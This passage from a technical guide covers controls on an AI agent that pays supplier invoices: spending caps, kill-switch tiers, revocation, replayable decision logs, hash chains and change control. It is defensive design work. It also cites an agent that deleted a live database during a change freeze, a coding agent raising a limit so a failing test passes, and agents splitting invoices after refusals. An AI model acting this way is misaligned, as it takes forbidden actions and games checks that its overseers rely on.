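If the example company needs 30 minutes to stop the agent, the first part is $5,000 × (10 + 40 × 0.5), or $150,000. Without the rate and daily limits, a program that makes two payments a second could make 3,600 in those 30 minutes, worth up to $18 million if the company has that much in the bank.

| Time to stop | Most the rate limit allows | Most with the whole daily cap unspent |
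|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| 30 minutes | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 hours | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| 3 hours | $650,000 | $600,000 |

Without a rate limit, a service making two payments a second could spend the full daily cap of $600,000 in one minute, before anyone had time to react. Wang acknowledges this weakness in his own design, where a burst of payments can use up the day's remaining budget within seconds. A rate limit alone is also inadequate, because it keeps allowing payments until someone notices the problem. Even with a daily cap, an unattended weekend would allow up to another $600,000 in payments each day, which is a good reason to make automatic payments only during working hours.

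The formula gives the most money that can leave. The likely loss is smaller, because most invoices are well under $5,000 and confirmed suppliers would probably return much of the money. The formula also helps in choosing what to improve. Stopping in 15 minutes instead of 30 saves up to $50,000, while halving the burst saves $25,000 but slightly delays the morning's invoices.

A limit far above normal activity does very little, and one too close to it interrupts ordinary work. *APEX* (2026), a payment system unrelated to Mercor's accounting test, shows the second effect. Its spending limits cut an agent's total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the limits blocked those over budget, as designed. These figures mostly reflect how tight the test budget was. The example company could look up its busiest hour in the past year and set its rate limit slightly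 above that level.

### Splitting payments to stay under the limit

A limit on each payment is easy to avoid by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. If a supplier bills a $20,000 repair as four invoices of $5,000, and its annual purchase order has enough left to cover them, each invoice passes all six rules. The service then pays $20,000 without the approval that a single invoice would have needed. The supplier may really have done the work in four visits, but a dishonest supplier could send the same invoices.

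A cumulative cap applies to the total of the payments. If the cap is $10,000 to one bank account in seven days, the service pays the first two invoices and refers the third to an approver. The approver should see all four invoices at once, because each looks ordinary by itself. The cap should apply to the bank account rather than the supplier number, in case two suppliers in the records share an account.

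Payments can also be split across currencies. Wang's system keeps a separate budget for each currency and doesn't convert between them, so no single cap covers all payments. The example company avoids the problem by paying automatically only in dollars. A company that pays in several currencies would have to convert every payment into one of them before adding it to the total.

Under a $10,000 weekly cap, someone who controls a confirmed account could still receive about $520,000 in a year by staying just below the limit. Adding a monthly or yearly cap would lower that figure, but a cap set too low would also block payments to the company's regular suppliers. Random checks of automatic payments are a better way to find small, steady fraud.

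### Reserving room under a cap

A correct total can still fail if two payments arrive together. Suppose the company has paid $595,000 of its $600,000 and the agent's two copies each propose a $4,000 payment at the same moment:

1. The service reads the total for the first payment: $595,000.
2. It reads the total for the second payment, which is still $595,000.
3. It calculates $599,000 for each, and both pass.
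4. It makes both payments, and the total reaches $603,000.

If $5,000 remains under the cap and two $4,000 payments are checked at the same time, both can pass and exceed the cap by $3,000. Fifty simultaneous payments could all pass in the same way. Atomic reservation prevents this by checking the cap and setting the money aside in one step that nothing can interrupt. The first payment reserves $4,000, which leaves $1,000, so the second fails the check and the service refers it to a person.

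In Wang's design, the system reserves the payment amount in the daily, weekly and monthly budgets together. It releases the reservation only if it fails to sign the payment. Once a signed payment has left the system, the money counts as spent, because the agent could still send it. The example company should likewise keep the reservation while a payment's outcome is unknown.

*APEX* calculates the day's spending only from completed payments. This keeps abandoned requests from using up the budget, but it also leaves out payments in progress, so two could pass the budget check at once unless another part of the system prevents this.

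### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known failure of this kind long predates AI agents. On August 1, 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

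Knight used a program called a router to divide each customer order into smaller orders and send them to the market. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight didn't test Power Peg again after the move.

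In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on that server, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight needed a limit on total trading, because the average trade was only about 100 shares and a limit on the size of each order would probably not have helped.

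Knight had limits, but they weren't connected to the router. The unintended trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it automatically. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups automatically shut down some strategies if they lost too much, but the router had no similar control.

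From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

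Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC (2013), it was the first case under the market access rule, which the agency had adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange to have controls that work before an order reaches it. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of SEC staff, describes the main requirements:

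- Block orders that would exceed a preset total for each customer or for the broker itself.
- Reject orders of the wrong price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.
- Keep the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.
- Coordinate the controls if separate systems cover different exchanges.

The market access rule for brokers doesn't apply to supplier payments, but an invoice agent needs much the same controls. The agent is in the position of the broker's customer, so it should have no way to change its own limits. Regulatory staff expect a broker to be able to explain why it chose a particular threshold. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, lists unreasonable daily limits among the problems FINRA's examiners have found, and says that temporary changes to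 a limit should revert to the original value.

Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the incident and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which is about spending limits for agents, reports a comparable oversight in its own software and suggests a question that would have exposed it: "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" The example company can switch off each limit in a test copy of the service and run its tests. If none fails, the company has no evidence that the limit works.

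### From slowing down to a full stop

Telling an agent to stop doesn't ensure that it will. *Bounded Loops* cites an incident from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after acknowledging the instruction not to touch it. The company should therefore put its stop control in the policy service.

The control can have several settings, so that staff don't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down:

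| Setting | What the service does | Who can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Cuts automatic payments from 40 an hour to 10 | The service itself, or anyone in accounts payable |
| Refer everything | Pays only what a person has approved | The service itself, or anyone in accounts payable |
| Hold | Accepts and checks proposals but pays nothing | Anyone in accounts payable |
| Full stop | Refuses all the agent's calls, including reads | The finance director, the head of security or their deputies |

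At the first setting, with the bucket already empty, another 30 minutes would cost at most $25,000. The second keeps urgent payments moving but would take up most of an approver's day. Holding payments during an investigation lets staff see what the agent proposes without sending any money. A full stop is necessary if the agent may be leaking data, because it can do that without making a payment.

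An employee should be able to tighten the setting quickly and alone, but loosening it should take two people, at least one of whom wasn't involved in the problem. The agent shouldn't be able to do either. In Wang's system, an agent can ask its owner to freeze or unfreeze it, but the system acts only on a message signed with the owner's key. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, someone must already have the authority to stop an AI system when an incident begins, because arranging it during the incident takes too long.

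Automatic triggers could include five account mismatches in an hour or a day's spending that reaches $540,000 before noon. A few doctored invoices could set off such a trigger, so it should slow payments or refer them for review rather than stop them.

Stopping new payments doesn't resolve those already under way:

- If the service hasn't sent a payment to the bank, it keeps the proposal and waits.
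- If it has sent the payment but received no reply, it asks the bank for the status. It shouldn't resend the request during a stop, even with the same idempotency key, because the first request may never have arrived and the second would then make the payment.
- If the bank has scheduled the payment for a later date, someone has to cancel it at the bank.
- If the payment has gone through, the company can only ask for the money back.

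Wang's freeze has the same limitation. The system stops signing for the agent, but it can't recall payments it has already signed or spending allowances it has already granted.

While payments are on hold, staff can pay urgent invoices themselves, using their own accounts and the usual separation of duties. They must record each payment in the accounting system, or the invoice will still look open and the service may pay it again after the restart. For the same reason, the service should recheck every held proposal against its rules.

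A one-day stop leaves about 200 unpaid invoices. The daily cap has room for only 40 extra average-sized payments, so clearing the backlog automatically would take five working days. To clear it sooner, managers could raise the cap temporarily, with a set end date, or approve some of the payments individually. Without an end date, the weaker limit could remain long after the backlog is cleared.

### Revoking access or waiting for it to expire

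With live revocation, a stop takes effect within seconds because the policy service checks a list of stopped agents at every call and again just before it pays. The list should identify agents rather than tokens, since the harness can request a new token. The authorization server should also stop issuing tokens to a stopped agent.

The alternative is to stop issuing tokens and let the current one expire. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires. If the token lasts 15 minutes and the agent received it just before the stop, the agent can make another 10 payments at 40 an hour, worth $50,000. That would raise the exposure for a 30-minute response from $150,000 to $200,000. With the example company's ten-minute tokens, the increase would be about $33,000. Without a rate limit or daily cap, waiting 15 minutes could cost $9 million.

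Live revocation requires an extra lookup for each call. That could burden a service answering thousands of read requests a second, where credential expiry may be good enough. At 200 payments a day, the extra load is negligible. If the policy service can't reach the revocation list, it should block all payments, because someone may have ordered a stop.

### When stopping does harm

Shutting down an agent can itself disrupt operations. Sultan Meghji, head of the consultancy Frontier Foundry and former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told American Banker that abruptly removing AI from payments or fraud screening without a fallback is "its own operational incident" (*72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). He recommends slowing the system first, then restricting it, then adding human approval, and stopping it completely only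 as a last resort.

The strength of this argument depends on what the agent does. If a fraud-screening agent stops, the bank must either release unscreened payments or delay every customer's payments. An invoice agent can usually stop for a day with little harm beyond a backlog and perhaps a few late fees, though a company that also uses it for payroll or taxes has less time.

Knight's experience shows the danger of relying too much on gradual steps. Its staff kept the router connected while they looked for the fault, and disconnecting it would almost certainly have lost less money. When money is leaving quickly and nobody knows why, the example company should hold all payments first and investigate afterwards. The gradual settings better suit an unexplained rise in referrals or a few odd proposals, where the daily cap and the bucket already limit the damage.

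The company also has to practice using its stop controls. Sumeet Chabria, who heads the consultancy Thoughtlinks, told American Banker that a kill switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control. He recommends a rehearsed plan that covers who has authority, what triggers a stop, what the fallback is, and who informs customers and the regulator. The example company could hold payments for half an hour on a quiet afternoon and time how long the stop takes. The measured time would also replace the assumed 30 minutes in the exposure formula.

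### Kill switches at banks

Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline about 72% of banks adds these two figures together and overstates what the survey found.

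In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34% of respondents chose kill switches as the weakest of four areas in their bank's plans. Some of them may work at banks that have a kill switch, and respondents at banks without one may have chosen another area. The survey also counted people rather than banks. Wolters Kluwer (2026) added to the confusion in its press release by describing the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The survey is reasonable evidence that many bankers worry about stopping a faulty AI system, but it doesn't establish how many banks can't stop one.

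Three unnamed sources told Reuters that examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have asked whether banks have kill switches and who has the authority to intervene (*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Daily Record). By October, the FDIC was asking similar questions, and the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on agents and how the banks can shut them down, Reuters reported (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

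On November 4, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence. For agents, the framework mentions least-privilege permissions, rate limits, kill switches, tested fallbacks and circuit breakers (controls that automatically halt activity that looks abnormal), according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). It also notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

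The OCC's AI supervisory framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it gives them a good idea of what an examiner may ask. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to check that they can suspend an agent, revoke its permissions, reverse its unauthorized actions and keep critical operations going by other means.

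## Recording decisions so that they can be replayed

After stopping a faulty agent, the example company needs a record of every decision to find out what went wrong. If the records are complete enough, staff can also replay them, which means running the recorded proposals through the policy service's rules again without moving any money. The replay program should have no write credential, so that a bug in it can't pay anyone.

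The word "replay" has different meanings in other systems. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a way of keeping evidence about agent runs, distinguishes rerunning a live model on recorded inputs from reconstructing a past run from sealed records. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, uses "replay" much as this section does, to mean rerunning the rules on a recorded action without running the agent or calling any tool. These meanings are unrelated to semantic replay, in which an agent gets two effects from one authorization.

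### What replay is for

Suppose the company learns in June that it paid $4,200 to a thief in March. Staff can run the March proposal through the March rules, using the facts recorded at the time. If the verdict is "allow" again, the service followed its rules, and the fault lies in the rules or the facts, perhaps because someone had already changed the account in the supplier record. If the verdict is different, the service had a bug, someone changed the rules without recording a new version, or someone altered the record.

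Replay also lets the company test a new rule on old proposals before the rule takes effect. Recorded proposals are better for this than past invoices alone, because they include the agent's own mistakes. Some products already do something similar. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that Styra replays past Open Policy Agent decisions against changed rules or data, and that Permit.io replays past authorization checks.

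The third use is recovery. If the service's database fails at 2 p.m. and staff restore last night's backup, the day's total returns to zero and the service loses its record of the morning's payments. With a log on separate storage, the service can replay the morning's records in order and restore the total, the used approvals and the idempotency keys. During the replay, it reuses the recorded payment results and sends no payments. If a record shows a payment with no reply, the service checks with the bank whether it went through.

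### What each record holds

For a $20,000 invoice that a manager approved, the record could look like this:

| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and digest | Pay $20,000 to `S-1042` for `INV-9230`; digest `b82d…` | Gives the rules their input and reveals changes to it |
| Agent and human principal | `invoice-agent`, working for `ap-manager` | Identifies who asked, and for whom |
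| Facts fetched at the time | 10:00; invoice open; account ending 4417 confirmed; $20,000 left on the order; $310,000 paid automatically that day | Gives the rules the rest of their input |
| Rule version | `payments-v7`, with a hash of the rules | Identifies which rules to run |
| Verdict and reasons | Refer: amount is over $5,000 | Gives replay a result to compare with |
| Approver | Finance manager, 10:05, for digest `b82d…` | Identifies who accepted the exact payment |
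| Execution result | Bank confirmed at 16:00 | Separates a decision to pay from a payment |
| Ledger entry number | `JE-55310` | Connects the decision to the books |

The service should record denials and expired referrals as well as payments. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (2026), a draft specification, points out that a log of actions cannot represent an action that didn't happen. If a thief's invoice fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth, a log of payments shows only the tenth attempt.

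A record can also differ from the decision it describes if one piece of code makes the decision and another writes the record. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao avoid this in AgentCap by building both in the same branch of the program. The example company can do the same, saving the verdict before it calls the bank and adding the bank's answer as another record.

Whether someone can reconstruct a decision can depend on how its records are organized, as well as on which files are kept. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 recorded runs of agents that develop trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor searched for specific pieces of evidence, with the same number of lookups each time. When the records were arranged by stage and linked together, it found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were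 unarranged, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. No decision could be replayed in either case. A person with unlimited time might find more in the unarranged files, but could not examine intermediate files that were missing.

Solozobov's benchmark tests for the related mistake of assuming that a log is enough to answer a question because the log exists. In 64 synthetic cases, checking only whether a trace existed overstated the evidence 75% of the time. Solozobov's own method, which asks separately about the actor, the authority, the policy and so on, never overstated the evidence, but its mean accuracy was only 56.25%. An assessor should therefore pick a few old payments and try to replay the decisions behind them.

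### Why the facts and the proposal must be stored

If replay looked up the facts again, it would deny almost all of last month's correct payments, because Rule 1 denies any payment for an invoice that isn't open, and every invoice the company has paid is now closed. A supplier may also have changed banks since then. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that investigate transactions, because calling a live tool on changed data answers a different question from using the tool's stored response.

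*Faramesh* recommends that the rules make no remote lookups. The service fetches the facts first and passes them to the rules, so the same code can run on live or stored facts. The time of day is one of those facts. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system whose rules can't read the computer's clock and receive the time as an input instead. If the rules read the clock, a rule that allows payments only until 5 p.m. would refuse every payment that staff replayed in the evening.

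*Proof of Execution* (2026) divides a decision's inputs into calculations that a program can repeat, data it can save, and unrepeatable inputs that nobody saved, which replay can't cover. If the company uses a second language model to flag suspicious invoices, the flag belongs with the saved data because running the model again might produce a different answer.

The agent's proposal also has to be recorded and reused in the replay. If the agent reread an old invoice during a test of a new rule and proposed $4,100 instead of $1,400, staff couldn't tell whether a changed verdict came from the new rule or the new proposal. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) solves this for whole agent runs by storing each model response under a hash of the complete request and using the stored response when the same request comes up in a replay. A strict mode also detects code that depends on something outside the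 log, such as the clock.

A new rule may need a fact that no old rule used. The company can't test "refer if the bank details changed in the past 30 days" unless its records include the date of the last change. Saving the whole supplier record and purchase order with each decision prevents most such gaps, but it puts more confidential data in the log.

### BIAN's decision record

The Banking Industry Architecture Network (BIAN), a standards group for banks, publishes a format that a company could start from. It is part of the Agent Governance Protocol, which BIAN's *AGP* describes as a stable draft at version 0.9. With the fields in BIAN's *Record policy decision*, the record for the doctored $4,200 invoice might be as follows (the values are invented):

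```
{
  "type": "PolicyDecision",
  "policy_decision_id": "pol-20418",
  "decision_ref": "dec-20418",
  "result": "require_approval",
  "matched_rules": ["rule-3-account-not-confirmed"],
  "obligations": ["call-supplier-on-file-number"],
  "evaluated_at": "2026-12-01T09:14:22Z"
}
```

This covers the verdict, the reasons and the time, and the format also allows a signature. It has no field for the facts and no explicit one for the rule version, although an optional block about ethical frameworks includes a policy reference. Other BIAN records fill some of the gaps. Event records in BIAN's *Append ledger event* identify the agent and its principal and can point to evidence, so a company could save the facts as evidence and refer to them there. In BIAN's *API Overview*, the request to carry out a payment links the policy decision to the approval and the idempotency key.

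The protocol also has a replay function, which BIAN's *Replay task event history* defines as returning a task's stored events in order. This helps an investigator read what happened, but to test a new rule, the company would have to write a program that reruns the rules. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* comes closer to providing the data for such a program, with a "Decision BOM" (bill of materials) that reconstructs all of a decision's inputs, context and outputs.

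### Cutting the limit from $5,000 to $3,000

Suppose the example company is considering a lower limit on automatic payments. It replays the 12,000 proposals from the past 60 working days (200 a day) and changes only the limit in rule 4. The results below are illustrative.

| Recorded verdict | Verdict with the $3,000 limit | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | 8,340 |
| Allow | Refer | 2,400 |
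| Refer | Allow | 30 |
| Refer | Refer | 1,170 |
| Deny | Deny | 60 |

Although the new rule is stricter, 30 proposals change from "refer" to "allow" because its lower limit means fewer payments count toward the $600,000 daily cap. These small payments came late on a few busy days, when automatic payments had nearly reached the cap under the old rule, and they now fit under it. Replay shows this only if it processes the proposals in order and recalculates the day's total. The total is the only recorded fact here that replay must not reuse, because it depends on the earlier verdicts.

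Referrals rise from 1,200 to 3,570, or from 20 a day to about 60. At two minutes each, the extra 2,370 reviews would have taken 79 hours, and daily review time would have grown from 40 minutes to about two hours.

To count the errors caught, staff check which of the changed verdicts were on payments they have since found to be wrong. Suppose they have found 30 wrong automatic payments from those 60 days, including duplicates and misread amounts. Twelve were for more than $3,000 each and totaled $48,000. The lower limit would have sent those 12 to a person, but the other 18 would still have gone out.

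Approvers may not catch every error referred to them, though. Even with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and approvers with three times as many referrals may well be less careful. If they caught half of the 12 errors, the company would have stopped $24,000 in wrong payments, with about 400 reviews for each error caught. At $40 an hour, the reviews cost $3,160. The change is worth making if the company would otherwise have permanently lost more than about 13% of that $24,000.

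Testing another limit takes only another run. If a $4,000 limit added 900 referrals and covered seven of the 12 errors, it would give more than half the benefit for well under half the work. The number of known errors is probably too low for either limit, because suppliers don't always report overpayments. Staff could estimate how many errors were missed by checking a random 100 of the 2,400 payments by hand, which would take a little over three hours.

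### What replay can't predict

Replay shows the decisions that new rules would have produced for old proposals, but the agent might have made different proposals under those rules. An agent that receives "refer: amount is over $3,000" might split the next invoice in two. Suppliers might do the same once they notice smaller bills get paid faster.

Chen recorded 360 runs in which three models worked on a database without restrictions, then replayed their proposals under various limits. Nothing had refused the agents during the recording, so the replays couldn't show how they would respond to a refusal. To find out, Chen ran the models live, five times on each of two tasks. After a first refusal, they made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further risky proposals, depending on the model and task. The model that made the most on one task made the fewest on the other. The test was small and used older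 models, so these averages are weak evidence about today's agents.

The stored facts also depend on decisions made under the old rules. If a person had rejected one of the 2,400 referred payments, more money would have stayed on that purchase order, and a later invoice might have passed rule 5. The error grows with the number of verdicts a new rule changes.

A company without past traffic can replay invented cases, but it will learn less from them than from real ones. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its scripted cases show only that the rules behave as specified, not how often incidents occur or how much work reviewers will have. The example company could follow its replay with a two-week trial of the $3,000 limit. If referrals are far below 60 a day and many new invoices are for $2,900, someone has adapted to the rule.

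### Append-only storage and hash chains

Replay is useful in an investigation only if nobody has edited the records. Append-only storage lets programs add records but not change or delete them, so staff correct a mistake by adding another record, as accountants do in a ledger. An administrator may still be able to bypass this restriction and alter records, but a hash chain makes such changes easier to detect.

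In a hash chain, each record includes a hash of the record before it. If someone changes $4,200 to $2,400 in record 500, that record's hash no longer matches the copy in record 501. To hide the change, the person has to replace the copy in record 501, which changes that record's hash too, and so on to the end of the log.

| What happened | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edited, removed or reordered an old record | Yes, unless they also rebuilt everything after it |
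| Someone rebuilt the log from that point on | Only if an outsider has an earlier copy of a later hash |
| Someone cut off the newest records | Only if an outsider has a hash from the missing part |
| The service recorded something false | No |
| The service never wrote the record | No |
| The bank didn't carry out the decision | No |

Signing each record makes rebuilding harder, except for someone who has the signing key. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026), a draft that expired in October, suggests publishing hashes to an outside log or having a separate service also sign each record. The example company could email the last hash of each day to its outside auditor. If someone later rewrote that day's records, the new hash would not match the auditor's copy, but the current day's records would be unprotected until that evening's email.

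BIAN's event log has a separate chain for each task. This makes a single task easy to check, but deleting a task's entire chain doesn't break any links in the others. The company would need a separate list of tasks to notice the deletion.

### Records that disappear without tampering

Jing found that the log of the Windows governance system lost records without an error message when several programs wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of records with two programs writing, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. In another 12 lines, only part of the record had reached the file. Jing then made each program lock the file and wait until its record was on the disk. This cut the losses to zero in five repetitions at each number of programs, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

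At 200 proposals a day, that delay doesn't matter. The company probably wouldn't lose records at Jing's rates either, since its decisions rarely coincide, but three copies of the agent at month-end could produce bursts. An ordinary database handles simultaneous writes itself and is a simpler choice than a shared text file.

A hash chain won't reveal these losses, because a record that never reached the log was never part of the chain. The possibility of loss also weakens Dembowski's argument that a missing denial record proves nobody consulted the policy. The service can number each proposal on arrival so that a lost record leaves a gap in the numbers. It also needs regular checks for damaged records, which Jing's software skipped without warning when it read the log.

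Long logs can be slow to search. With 50,000 lines, Jing's system took 676 milliseconds to find its oldest record and 164 milliseconds to find a new one. Reading from the end of the file reduced the time for a new record to under one millisecond, but the oldest still took 228 milliseconds. If the example company writes three records per invoice, it will reach 50,000 records in about four months, so it should index them from the start.

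### Retention and confidential data

A log detailed enough for replay contains bank details, prices and the names of the people who approved payments. Chen's design limits the exposure by keeping separate streams. One holds the model's outputs and debugging data, which the company can later redact or delete. Another permanently holds the facts that matter in a dispute, such as the decision and the result. Shared identifiers connect the streams, so each can have its own retention period and list of readers. The agent doesn't need access to either stream. The example company might keep the model's text for 90 days and the decision records for as long as its other accounting records.

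The company may have to delete personal data, but removing it from a chained record breaks the chain. *Faramesh* puts only hashes of the action and the facts in the chained record, so the full data can be stored elsewhere. The company can then delete the data and still verify the chain, although it can no longer replay that decision. A plain hash of a bank account number gives little protection, since someone could hash every possible number until one matched. The company should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and delete that value along with the data.

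The law may also require a log. Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers automatic logging by high-risk AI systems, and Solozobov reports that the planning date for the main group of these systems is now December 2, 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not paying supplier invoices, so a lender's agent could need such a log even if an invoice agent doesn't. BIAN states that its ledger satisfies Article 12, but whether a company's own log does will depend on what the company records in it.

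## Protecting the policy service and checking that nothing writes around it

The most serious objection to the proposal-only design is that it gives one program all write authority. An attacker who takes over the policy service can make any payment the bank will accept and can also switch off the rules, limits and log. If the service breaks, every agent's payments stop, whereas a fault in an agent with its own key stops only that agent's work.

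The alternative is to spread the authority over many agents, and whether that is safer depends on how narrow their keys are. Suppose the example company grows to ten agents and has $3 million in the bank. In the table, which uses invented odds, a thief has a 2% chance each year of taking over any given agent and a 1% chance of taking over the policy service.

| Who can write | Chance of a takeover in a year | Most the thief can take at once | Average loss a year |
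|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents with broad keys | 18% | $3 million | $550,000 |
| Ten agents, each with its own $60,000 account | 18% | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| One policy service | 1% | $3 million | $30,000 |
| One policy service, with a bank limit of $800,000 a day | 1% | $800,000, if staff notice within a day | $8,000 |

With these numbers, ten narrow accounts are safer than one service with no outside limit, so the objection is partly right. But an agent that pays $500,000 of invoices a day can't work from a $60,000 account, and if ten agents hold broad keys instead, misuse of any one key could lose the full $3 million. If all ten agents run on the same model, the same hidden instruction may work on all of them, and the narrow accounts would then lose a total of $600,000.

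### Making the service harder to take over

The 1% figure is based on the assumption that the service is harder to take over than an agent. That is plausible, because hidden text can't loosen the service's rules, so a thief would need a software bug, a stolen password or an insider.

A small code base leaves fewer places for bugs. Jing's governance layer for Windows commands has 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules. An engineer could read it in a day or two, but it still had four defects. The example company can keep its service to about that size by putting reports, dashboards and invoice scanning in other programs.

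The write credential belongs in a hardware security module, a device that signs requests with a private key but never releases the key, or in a cloud provider's managed equivalent. Attackers who break into the service can then use the key only while they have access to the service. Some banks and accounting systems accept only an ordinary secret string, which the service must read to send, so an attacker inside the service could copy it. A managed key store still helps, because it records each time a program fetches the secret and lets staff replace it in one place.

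The company can also split the service into two programs on separate machines. The decider applies the rules and signs each verdict, but has no write credential. The executor has the credential and acts only on a signed verdict. Before it pays, it repeats a few simple checks:

- The account number is the one in the supplier record.
- The amount is at most $5,000, or a manager has signed the payment's digest with a key that the decider doesn't have.
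- The day's automatic payments stay within $600,000.

The executor also requires a person's signature on any change to bank details. An attacker who takes over the decider can sign false verdicts, but the money will go only to confirmed accounts, up to the daily cap. Taking over the executor would give the attacker the credential, which can be used without verdicts. The split therefore helps only if the executor is harder to reach than the decider, which it should be if it accepts connections only from the decider and its code rarely changes. Jing's system separates its gate from its executor in much the same way.

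The bank's own limits still apply after a complete takeover of the service, provided the service's login can't change them. An $800,000 limit leaves $200,000 a day for payments that a person has approved. If the bank offers a list of permitted payees, the company can let only staff add to it, so a thief who controls the service can't pay a new account. Someone then has to enter each new supplier's account in two places. The accounting system may also let the company bar the service from accounts it never needs, such as payroll or share capital.

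### Who can change the rules

Anyone who can edit the policy service's rule file can get around its controls without breaking into the service, for example by changing a limit from `5000` to `500000`. A thief could do this to steal money, and a well-meaning coding agent could do it to make a failing test pass. If the company's engineers use a coding agent and the company automatically installs the agent's code changes, the agent can write to the ledger indirectly.

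Jing's results rest on the assumption that the agent can't modify the gate, the rules or the log. For the example company, the same protection has to cover:

- the service's code and the outside libraries it uses
- the rules, the limits and the list of approvers
- the tests, and the tools that build and install new versions
- the logs, the alerts and the list of stopped agents

Agents can still draft changes to any of these except the logs, as long as the draft has no effect until people accept it. Under two-person change control, nobody can put a change into operation alone:

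1. One person submits the exact change with a reason. If an agent drafted it, the person who asked for the draft counts as the author.
2. Staff run the tests and replay recent proposals under the new version.
3. A second person reads the change and the list of verdicts that would differ, then approves the digest of that version.
4. The installation tool accepts only a version with that approval, and confirms that every server is running it. Knight Capital missed one server in eight.
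5. A separate program regularly compares the running code and rules with the approved digest, and alerts both people if they differ.

The last check needs a separate program because anyone who alters the service could also remove a check inside it. Jing likewise stored digests of the gate and the rules where the agent couldn't write.

A finance director who doesn't read code can still be a useful second reviewer for rule changes. If the replay shows that 40 payments to one supplier would change from "refer" to "allow", the director can ask why. But replay won't expose code that behaves normally until a certain date, so changes to the program itself need review by a second engineer, whom a small company may have to hire from outside.

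An administrator has to be able to repair the system that enforces the approvals, and can probably switch them off too. The company can lock this administrator account, require two people to unlock it, and alert the finance director whenever anyone uses it. As with the stop controls, tightening a limit in an emergency should need only one person.

### When the service stops

The example company's policy service should fail closed, meaning that nothing gets through when a check can't run. For supplier invoices due in 30 days, a delay does little harm, and if the service failed open, letting everything through, thieves would have a reason to crash it. Failing open is sometimes sensible elsewhere. For example, card networks approve some purchases themselves when a customer's bank doesn't answer, because refusing every shopper would cost more than a few bad purchases.

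The company then needs to know how long it may have to manage without the service. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.76 hours a year.

| Availability | Time down in a year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |

The policy service can make payments only while its database, the accounting system and the bank connection also work. If each of the four is available 99.9% of the time and they fail at different times, payments stop for about 35 hours a year. A second copy of the service reduces the downtime, but both copies have to share one record of the day's payment total.

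The timing of the 8.76 hours matters more than the total. Nobody would notice if they were spread evenly over the year, at less than a minute and a half a day, but in one stretch they would fill a full working day, which could be the day payroll is due.

Suppose the bank needs payroll instructions by 5 p.m. on Thursday to pay staff on Friday. A manual fallback could work as follows:

1. On Wednesday, the finance director approves the payroll file and saves a copy outside the service.
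2. At 2 p.m. on Thursday, if the service is still down, a named manager orders the fallback.
3. One employee uploads the file to the bank's website with their own login. Another compares the total and the number of payees with the approved copy, then releases the payment.
4. Staff record the payment in the ledger before anyone restarts the service.

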